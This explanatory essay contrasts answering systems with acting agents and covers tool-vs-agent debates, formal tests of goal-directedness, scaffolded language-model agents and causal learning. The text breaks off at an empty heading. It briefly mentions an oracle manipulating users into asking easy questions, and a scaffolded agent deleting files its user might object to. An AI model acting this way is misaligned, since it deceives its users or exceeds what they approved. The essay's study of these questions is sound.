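# Instrumental and epistemic intelligence: how an agent that acts differs from a system that answers questions

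## What is the difference between answering and acting?

Epistemic intelligence is skill at forming accurate beliefs, while instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving goals by choosing actions and carrying them out. A weather forecaster depends on epistemic intelligence. When she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time, which statisticians call calibration. A ship's captain needs good forecasts too, but he also has to choose a course, hold it, and change it when the wind shifts. His employer judges him by whether the cargo reaches port.

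Machines differ in the same way. An *answering system* only answers queries. Examples include route planners and programs that estimate the probability of a fracture from an X-ray image. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions based on what it predicts they will cause. To act, it needs an *effector*, which is any channel through which a system changes its surroundings, such as a robot arm, a laboratory instrument or a command line. The distinction is less clear when a person asks a good answering system what an agent should do next.

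### From rationality to intelligence

Philosophers usually frame the contrast as one between two kinds of rationality. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki page *Instrumental vs. epistemic rationality*, epistemic (or theoretical) rationality concerns what to believe, and instrumental (or practical) rationality concerns what to do. The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives fuller definitions, reproduced in a Harvard seminar handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011). A person shows epistemic rationality when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and refrains from believing what it makes improbable. She shows instrumental rationality when she takes the means to her ends. An end is what someone aims at for itself, and a means is what she does for the sake of an end. In Way's example from *Instrumental Rationality*, a smoker who decides to quit would be rational to stop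 buying cigarettes and spend less time around other smokers, and irrational to take no steps at all.

Some philosophers treat epistemic rationality as a kind of instrumental rationality whose goal is true belief. Kelly disagrees, using the example of someone who overhears the ending of a film she wanted to see unspoiled. She has good reason to believe what she heard, even though believing it serves none of her goals. If Kelly is right, the standard for rational belief doesn't depend on goals, and there is no contradiction in the idea of a system that meets it without pursuing any.

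"Epistemic intelligence" and "instrumental intelligence" are less settled labels for the same contrast, and replacing "rationality" with "intelligence" changes the meaning. Philosophers often use "rational" for coherence among a person's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mixes her drink from a bottle that, unknown to her, contains petrol. Her action fits her beliefs and intention but does not get her a gin and tonic. "Instrumental intelligence" here means skill at achieving ends, which would include identifying what is in the bottle, so it includes a good deal of epistemic skill.

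Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) point out in *Practical Reason* that deliberation about what to do is practical both because its subject is action and because it moves people to act. In humans the two usually go together, but a program can calculate only about actions and still do nothing except print text.

### Which ability does "intelligence" name?

Definitions of intelligence disagree on how answering differs from acting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on the risks of advanced AI, says in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that he means something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This description is narrower than the term, because it leaves out carrying out the plan. Prediction is an epistemic skill and planning is thought about action, so a system that made excellent plans but never executed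 one could satisfy the whole definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divide intelligence into two separate abilities, predicting the world and steering it. Yudkowsky had drawn a similar distinction for rationality in his 2009 essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*; a forum summary of it contrasts methods of finding out the truth with methods of making the world more as we would like it.

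The best-known formal definition of intelligence is instrumental. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached this wording by comparing definitions from psychology and elsewhere, more than 70 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field. One definition they reject, from the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon in 1921, comes close to pure epistemic intelligence. It defines intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person possesses. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and they require that an agent be able to use its knowledge for some purpose.

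The library is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it forms no beliefs and cannot answer a question that its books leave open, so it lacks epistemic intelligence too. Legg and Hutter also argue that nobody could observe the intelligence of a system without an objective, and that such intelligence would have no practical consequence. But examiners observe the accuracy of answers all the time. Legg and Hutter could reply that an exam candidate does have an objective, which is to give correct answers, but that reply defines "objective" so broadly that every answering system has one.

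Contributors to online AI forums have proposed the opposite usage, in which "intelligence" means the epistemic ability to build accurate models from experience, and "competence" means the ability to achieve goals. Their main example is an agent that loses its legs. It can now achieve far fewer goals in most environments, so its score on Legg and Hutter's definition falls, yet hardly anyone would call it less intelligent. On this view, competence depends on sensors, limbs and speed as well as thought. The example shows that Legg and Hutter's definition measures a whole system, including its body.

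The choice of word matters because people draw conclusions from it. Suppose a laboratory announces a system more intelligent than any human. On Legg and Hutter's reading, this implies that the system is better than people at getting things done, while on the forum reading it implies only that the system has a better picture of the world than we do. What the system could do with that picture is a separate question.

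### The loop and the single pass

Legg and Hutter describe an agent by the signals it exchanges with an environment. They take this scheme from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent then uses its *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed so far. That action may change the environment, and so change what the agent observes next.

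The history of the exchange is a sequence o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o is an observation, r a reward and a an action. The policy π gives the probability of each possible action for any such history. The environment μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, and these probabilities can depend on all earlier actions. For example, a programming agent runs a test and observes a failure. Its policy selects an edit, the edit changes the file, and when the agent runs the test again, the result reflects that edit.

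A system that answers a query in a single pass receives no information about what the reader does with the answer unless she types a new query. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of recent designs, describes generative AI as a linear pipeline from prompt to output and contrasts it with agents that receive results from software tools partway through a task.

Many current systems fall between these descriptions. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an answering system agentic if it has either of two capabilities. The first is control over its own work, meaning that it breaks a goal into parts, poses intermediate queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop. The second is access to an environment that it can inspect and modify. Only the second gives the system an effector. A system that privately revises its drafts before replying still only answers. The user may be unable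 to tell which kind of system she is using, because they all return a response.

The formal loop also covers plain answering. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses one earns an average of 50 cents a round, and a player who always guesses two earns 25. The guess counts as an action, but it affects only the payment. A player who kept silent would see the same sequence of heads and tails. In the programming case, by contrast, the edit changes what the agent will see next. Formally, an agent acts on the world when its later observations depend on its earlier actions. This dependence can be strong, weak or absent, depending on the environment.

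To turn their definition into a number, Legg and Hutter first ask how much reward an agent collects over time, and they show why the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and stays with it, while another spends 80 cycles trying things out, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. One common remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent in effect plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the factor, some task requires planning further ahead than it allows.

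Their final measure adds up performance over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, scaled to be at most 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, and it serves as a theoretical yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses it this way to partly ground its informal notions of human-level and superhuman AI. The measure scores a policy over a whole course of interaction, so a single answer counts only as one action among many.

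### The Google Maps example

In 2012, the difference between answering and acting became a point of dispute over how to build safe AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that the institute took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent, and he gave Google Maps as a counterexample.

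Suppose a driver asks a program for the way to the airport. The program finds three routes, of 25, 31 and 40 minutes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow the route, change the settings and ask again, or ignore it. A self-driving car that does the same calculation also picks the 25-minute route, but then sets off. Karnofsky reduces the comparison to two steps, where P is the quantity the user wants to maximise and D is the available data.

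| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would do most for P, given D | Calculate which action would do most for P, given D |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the good alternatives | Carry out that action |

In Wallace and Kiesewetter's terms, the tool's reasoning is practical in its subject but not in its issue, or result. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) uses nearly the same contrast to explain today's systems: generative AI can write a travel itinerary, while agentic AI also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other commitments.

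Karnofsky's *tool* and what Bostrom and others call an *oracle* both only answer questions, but they are not quite the same. Karnofsky read the discussions of oracles as being about an AI with a utility function, a rule for ranking outcomes that the system works to satisfy. In those discussions, the AI's makers either confine it or try to design the function so that it answers helpfully. Karnofsky's tool has no such function. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, lists among Bostrom's concerns that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, which a tool such as a route planner would be unlikely to do.

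In the table, the step from tool to agent looks small. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most modern software, and so could freely choose which version of step 2 to write. He also thought that a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent. Gwern also sees tools and agents as closely related, but argues that agents can perform better. In his view, an agent can always limit itself to communicating, so it can match a tool where action is useless and outperform it where action helps, provided it has enough data to learn which situation it is in.

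But the table shows only one turn of the loop. Both columns begin with the same data, but after the agent acts, its data include the result. Karnofsky saw this and suggested that a tool could recommend what further data to collect, or could have a fixed list of harmless ways to collect it. The amount of work in the second step of the agent's column, "carry out that action", also varies widely. A bank transfer may take a single command, while the drive to the airport takes thousands of small steering corrections, many of them in response to things that were not in any data set when the car set off.

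## Is reasoning about means enough to make an agent?

Karnofsky's tool and his agent both begin with the same calculation, which produces a belief about means, of the form "to get E, do M". According to an old argument in philosophy, no number of such beliefs is enough to make anyone act.

"To get E, do M" is a claim about how the world works. It is true or false regardless of what anyone wants, so a person who doesn't care about E can still believe it. Suppose that the way to open a certain safe is to drill two centimetres to the left of the dial. An insurance assessor and a burglar both believe this on the same evidence, but the assessor puts it in a report and the burglar drills. Their shared belief can't explain this difference. The explanation is that the burglar has adopted opening the safe as an end and the assessor has not. Teaching the assessor more about drills, alarms and the guards'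 rounds wouldn't make her drill, because even a complete plan for the burglary is only a longer chain of claims about what leads to what, which she could write out and check for errors without acting on it.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the argument its best-known form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In his view, we learn by reasoning which causes have which effects, but this knowledge doesn't move us if we care about neither. It becomes a motive only through a desire or an aversion. Followers of Immanuel Kant reject part of this, because they hold that reason can also give a person ends. On their view, the judgement that she ought to help a stranger may alone move her to help. But their dispute with Hume is about which beliefs can supply an end. Kant too thought that reason requires a person to take the means only if she wills the end, so both sides can agree about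 the assessor.

Aristotle claimed that practical reasoning ends in action. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that only thought directed at some end moves anything. In *On the Movement of Animals* he describes a man who reasons that he needs a covering, that a cloak is a covering, and that he must therefore make a cloak. The conclusion, he says, is an action. Read literally, this means that a route planner which displays the fastest road has not reached a conclusion. But if someone stops the man just before he starts on the cloak, his reasoning is no worse than if he had been free to make it. Many later philosophers therefore say that practical reasoning ends in an intention. The route planner doesn't reach that kind of conclusion either, because it has no intention to travel.

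### The shopper and the detective

An example in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, shows what adopting an end changes. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Now suppose the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can correct it by going back for butter. It would be absurd for him to change the list to "margarine" instead. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, because the detective tries to make his record fit the world, while the shopper tries to make the world fit his list.

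The wording of a text therefore doesn't show which of the two it is. That depends on what happens when the text doesn't match the world, which one can check in a machine without asking what the machine wants. If a thermometer reads 20 in a room at 17 degrees, the reading is wrong and a technician should recalibrate it. A thermostat set to 20 in the same room starts the heater, because the room has to change, not the setting. Likewise, the words "restart the server" in a language model's output could be a line from a manual, a forecast of what an engineer will do next, or a command. They work like the shopper's list if a program executes them and then tries something else when the server stays down.

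Shoppers sometimes change their lists, for instance by writing "margarine" when the shop has run out of butter. But they do this for the sake of a further goal, such as baking a cake, and they are still trying to change the world to achieve that goal.

### Two accounts of what an agent needs

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, treat ends as one ingredient of agency among several. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher. They offer no strict definition and instead describe seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

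1. *Representation*: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals or values, and spending resources such as energy or thought on achieving them.
3. *Expectation*: using goals and representations together to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. *Decision-making*: selecting a behaviour, by expected value or some other criterion, and starting it.
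5. *Planning and self-monitoring*: working out sequences of actions over time and carrying them out.
6. *Learning*: detecting when an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising the expectation.
7. *Autonomy*: doing all of this more or less without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light has almost none of these, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a few. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand in a current might follow exactly the same path and have none of the seven. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call the larva an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up.

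Karnofsky's route planner does well on representation, expectation and the calculating side of planning. It does poorly on the parts of capacities 4 and 5 that require starting a behaviour and carrying it out. Goal-directedness is harder to judge, because the planner's calculations do rank short journeys above long ones. Chai and Railton's wording helps because it is about what a system uses its resources for. The planner uses computing time to find the fastest route, but it uses no resources to get anyone to take it.

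*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, which determine how much it can change. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome in the environment to another when all else is equal. Reasoning about means falls entirely under intelligence, so on this account an agent also needs affordances and goal-directedness.

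An intelligent system can lack either affordances or goals. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. (Many such patients can blink, and some have dictated whole letters that way, so even a very small affordance can be enough to communicate when other people are there to interpret it.) *The Scientist AI*, a later overview of the same research programme by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a highly intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals, which "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". The programme aims to build an AI of roughly this kind, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

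Some of Bengio and colleagues' examples of goal-directedness are open to question. They say that a classifier trained purely for accurate probabilities has no goals, but that one which artificially gives double weight to one class has a preference. If the designers of a classifier that screens X-rays give tumours double weight, because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, it will flag more of the doubtful cases. When it flags a healthy lung, the flag is what needs correcting, as with the detective's record. The hospital prefers that fewer patients die, and the bias in the classifier's reports serves that preference. By definition, a goal-directed system prefers some outcome in the environment, and it is doubtful that a label on an X-ray is one.

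### Would it behave differently if its actions had other effects?

Both accounts assume that one can find out whether a system has goals. That isn't easy, because things can serve a purpose by accident. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They therefore define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

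They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese in 70% of trials (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and stepping left gets it in 30%. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials, the two success rates swap. A mouse that is after the cheese starts going left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right doesn't change.

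The mouse adjusts its steps to the ice, so it evidently cares where it lands, but perhaps only because of the cheese. In a further experiment to test this, the experimenter lets a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it lands, and then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse still adjusts its steps, it values the position for its own sake; otherwise, the position was only a means to the cheese.

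In practice, this method works only if the system has a way to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure identifies agents correctly also assumes that every agent responds to every change with its best possible policy, which no real mouse does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system's observed behaviour. A device description is a set of reactions, such as "when there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the moves the system made. If both kinds are considered equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' rule the ratio of these probabilities gives the odds that the system is an agent.

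Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small maze that contained four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 900 to one. The method can also classify something as an agent when it acts inefficiently. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a set of simple reactions would be unlikely to get there. (All these odds are calculated from the log-probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.)

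The two tests give different results for an important class of machines. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, includes a neural network that proposes strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent. The network alone would not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would still play for more. Only the training process would respond to the new rules, by producing a different network. Kenton and colleagues accept this result for learned policies in general, and conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that created them.

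### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of how much it helps, in predicting a system's choices, to suppose that it is pursuing a particular goal. They build a model of something that pursues the goal, with competence adjustable from aimless to perfect, and choose the level of competence that best fits the system's behaviour. They score the model's predictions by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices the system made. Then they subtract the score for a pure guess, which gives every option the same probability. The difference is the system's goal-directedness towards that goal.

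Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives the step towards the cheese a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A random guess between the two options averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options, because the model predicts it perfectly and has an average log-probability of 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

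Consistent with the argument about means, a system always scores zero on this measure for a goal that it can't affect, however much it knows about it. A perfect rain forecaster, for example, has no goal-directedness towards rain. But any system that behaves predictably gets the top score for some goal defined over its own actions, because the goal can simply be to do whatever the system already does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The goal has to concern something that the text brings about.

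The score also can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a goal only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the goal. Similarly, someone who sees a woman save money every month can't tell whether she is a miser or wants a house. An experiment like Kenton and colleagues' could distinguish the two by making the money worthless and checking whether she keeps collecting it.

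*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how much of its ability a language model uses for the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues tested the relevant abilities separately on subtasks, then compared the model's performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for later ones. The method is still useful because it separates knowing the means to a goal from using them, which an ordinary test score does not.

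### Is agency only in the eye of the interpreter?

Both the agent-or-device odds and the goal-directedness score come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of explaining things the *intentional stance*. One objection is that this seems to make agency depend on who is describing the system. A being that could calculate the path of every atom in a mouse could predict its behavior without ascribing goals to it.

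Orseau and colleagues accept that their odds are subjective, and one of their runs shows how much this can matter. The triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. The agent description fitted these moves much better than the device description if the agent could change its goal along the way, but the device description fitted the same moves better if the agent had to keep a single goal.

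Still, the interpreter has less freedom than the objection suggests. Once an observer has decided which descriptions to consider, the result of the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Dennett himself thought that the intentional stance picks out real patterns, which an observer who refuses to use it will miss. Kenton and colleagues' definition leaves even less to the interpreter, because an observer can test its prediction by moving the cheese and seeing whether the mouse changes direction.

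Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the search for agency inside individuals. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing" agency, as if it were a quantity. They also suspect that companies present their products as agents so that the products can take the blame. This concern is valid whatever agency turns out to be. They also cite research in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent and others did not. But whether a program changes its commands when the commands begin to have different effects doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. If "agency" refers only to a social status, we will need another word for the difference between programs that adapt in this way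 and programs that don't.

A more technical form of the worry is harder to answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on where the measurer draws the boundary between the system and its environment, what they count as a goal, and which changes in the system they count as adapting. Formal tests support this. By Kenton and colleagues' test, AlphaGo's network is not an agent on its own, but it is part of one when the training process is included. MacDermott and colleagues' score depends heavily on which variables are chosen as possible goals. This doesn't make the answer arbitrary, since speed is also relative to a frame of reference and can still be measured reliably. But anyone who calls a system an agent should say where they have drawn its boundary. Someone who wants to know how a program will cope with surprises after its release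 should draw the boundary around the released program, because the people who trained it won't be there to adjust it.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language model

Thermostats are the traditional borderline case. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is too cold, making it colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat and its design process together do count as one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". On MacDermott and colleagues'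 measure, a working thermostat should score very high, since the goal of reaching the set temperature predicts nearly everything it does. If someone unplugs the heater, the thermostat's score drops to zero. The tests disagree because the thermostat's wiring gives it something like an end but no knowledge of how to reach it, whereas the insurance assessor knows the means but lacks the end.

A chess engine in analysis mode is closer to the assessor. The user enters a position, and the engine searches thousands or millions of continuations and displays the best move. It does this for White and, if the user then asks about the reply, for Black. Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but it is hard to say which side an engine in analysis mode prefers to win.

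Whether the engine passes Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what counts as its action. If a programmer changed the rules in the engine's search so that whoever gives checkmate loses, the engine would recommend different moves, so its choices within the imagined game do respond to their consequences. But in the actual world, the engine only puts a move on a screen. If a user panics whenever he sees a recommended sacrifice, plays it badly and loses, a quieter suggestion would give him a better chance, yet the engine will keep showing him the sacrifice. It reasons about the means to victory with superhuman skill, but nothing in it is directed at the user winning his game.

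Suppose someone asks a language model whether to use hot or cold water on a bloodstain, and it answers "cold". If chemists found that hot water worked better, an up-to-date model would answer "hot". That would not show that it aims at clean shirts, because the editor of a laundry manual would make the same correction. A proper test has to change the answer's effect. Suppose instead that cold water does work best, but this user always does the opposite of what she reads, and the model has learned this. A system that aims at a clean shirt will answer "hot" so that she uses cold water, while a system that only reports what works will still answer "cold".

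A current chatbot's response in that situation would probably depend on how it was trained and how she words the question. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The resulting model might aim to give a reply that looks helpful without aiming to get the shirt clean. In any case, it can reply only once, so it can't try again if the stain stays.

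A developer can connect the same model to a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and connects its outputs to effectors. Suppose a user types "get the website running again". The scaffold passes this to the model with a description of the machine. The model returns a command to restart the server, and the scaffold executes it, but gets an error because the disk is full. The scaffold calls the model again with the original request, the earlier command and the error message, and the model looks for old log files to delete. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a purely predictive system into an agent in much this way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

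This arrangement does better on Kenton and colleagues' test than AlphaGo's network does, although training has stopped in both cases. Suppose the restart command shuts down the database on this machine. That result appears in the text the model receives next, and a competent model stops using the command. Its behaviour adapts to the effects of its actions while its weights stay fixed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can now be applied too, because the commands affect whether the website runs, and one can test how well that goal predicts them.

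Neither part would be much of an agent alone. The scaffold can't generate commands, and a purely predictive model has no goal involving this website. Together they work as an agent because the scaffold repeats the request at every call. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires some lasting state that keeps track of which goal it is, and here that state is the one-line request. If a programmer deleted the line after the second call, the model would still produce plausible commands, but nothing would keep them directed at the website.

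### Ends that someone else supplies

The system got its end, the website, from the user, and one may doubt that an end taken from someone else is enough for agency. Chai and Railton note that the goals of current AI agents come mostly from people. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, or an engineer sets a task for a coding system, and the system chooses only the subgoals and plans. Humans and other animals can also form new ends and give up old ones. Chai and Railton don't conclude from this that AI agents are not really agents. In their scheme, agents have each capacity to different degrees, so a system can be highly capable of planning while having little autonomy.

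Anscombe's example of a man shopping from a list supports them. She says the list relates to his purchases in the same way whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him. If the list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in either case. His agency depends on his having taken up the list as something to carry out.

One could reply that the shopper had his own reasons for following the list, such as wanting a quiet evening or liking cake, and that he could have ignored it. Similarly, a taxi driver goes to the airport because she wants the fare. When a machine follows an instruction, it is less obvious what further goal of its own that serves.

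MacDermott and colleagues' work suggests an answer. Suppose a robot goes to a red door when its user says "red" and to a blue door when she says "blue", and she says each word half the time. An observer who looks only at the doors will find no preference for either colour, and the robot's score will be zero. If the observer includes the instruction in the description of the goal, the score rises to the full 0.69. The robot is aiming at whichever door its user names, and that aim stays the same while the doors change. The user chooses the door each time, but training gave the robot its disposition to go where she says. Training is still an origin outside the system, but evolution and upbringing gave people many of their ends, and few would say that a mother's concern for her child is therefore not her own.

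A system working toward an end that someone else set can still take on ends that nobody gave it. The user who asked for a working website didn't mention disk space. The model worked out that freeing some was a means to what she wanted, and the system then treated that as something to achieve, looking for files to delete and checking whether it had deleted enough. She might have objected if she had known which files it would choose.

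## What can be learned only by acting?

When the system in the website example deletes some old log files and the server starts, the user gets what she asked for, and the system learns why the server was down, which the error message had only suggested. Chai and Railton make the general point that an agent acts on an expectation and the result can differ from it, so every action also tests the agent's picture of the world. An answering system can't run such a test, but it may not need to if its data already show what happened to thousands of other servers. How much it loses depends on what those records show.

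### Seeing and doing

Suppose a hospital has seen 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of them mild cases and half severe. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. The doctors save it for the patients who seem to need it most, so they give it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. Their records look like this:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
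|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Severe | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

The drug helps both mild and severe cases, yet in the bottom row the patients who took it did worse, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If a system knows only the bottom row and someone asks how likely a patient on the drug is to recover, it should say 54%, and its forecasts will be well calibrated. But the same figures will mislead a doctor who asks whether to prescribe the drug. In a randomised trial, where a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the treated and untreated groups would each be about half mild and half severe, and 70% would recover with the drug and 60% without it.

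The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these two quantities different notations. P(recovery | drug) is 0.54, the recovery rate among people seen to take the drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.70, the rate if someone sets the variable from outside. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines "do" as removing the influence of whatever normally determines the variable, which here is severity, and the coin removes it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining, which includes asking what would have happened if things had gone differently. He argues that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

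If nobody recorded severity, more records of the same kind don't help. Imagine a second hospital where the disease has only one form and the drug cuts the recovery rate from 76% to 54%. The two hospitals' records would look the same whether they covered 2,000 patients or two million, but a trial would soon reveal the difference. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables whose observed statistics can be described in a constant number of bits, while describing the effects of interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². These are worst cases, so they don't show how much observations leave out in a typical system.

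Sometimes records are enough. If the hospital did note severity, an analyst can take the recovery rate for each group on the drug and weight it by the group's share of all patients: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, the same as in the trial. This helps because many experiments would be too expensive or plainly wrong, such as putting pregnant women under stress to see what it does to the fetus. But the analyst has to know that severity came first and influenced the prescription, which the table doesn't show. Suppose instead that the doctors had assigned the drug by coin toss and recorded severity a week after treatment. Then the same numbers would mean that the drug makes most people severely ill, and its real effect would be to lower the recovery rate from 76% to 54%. Pearl (2013) notes in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that educators have begun to use the paradox to show that avoiding it takes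 causal considerations rather than statistical ones.

The hospital's doctors were acting the whole time, and their records were still misleading. People learn what their actions do only if they can separate the effects of an action from their reasons for taking it. An agent has an advantage over someone who reads its records later. It chooses each action based on what it has observed, so if it keeps those observations, it has a record of everything that influenced its choice. It can then compare occasions when it observed the same things but acted differently, provided there were any. A doctor who gives the drug to every severe patient and to no mild ones can't distinguish the drug's effect from that of severity, however careful her notes are.

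### Choosing the next question

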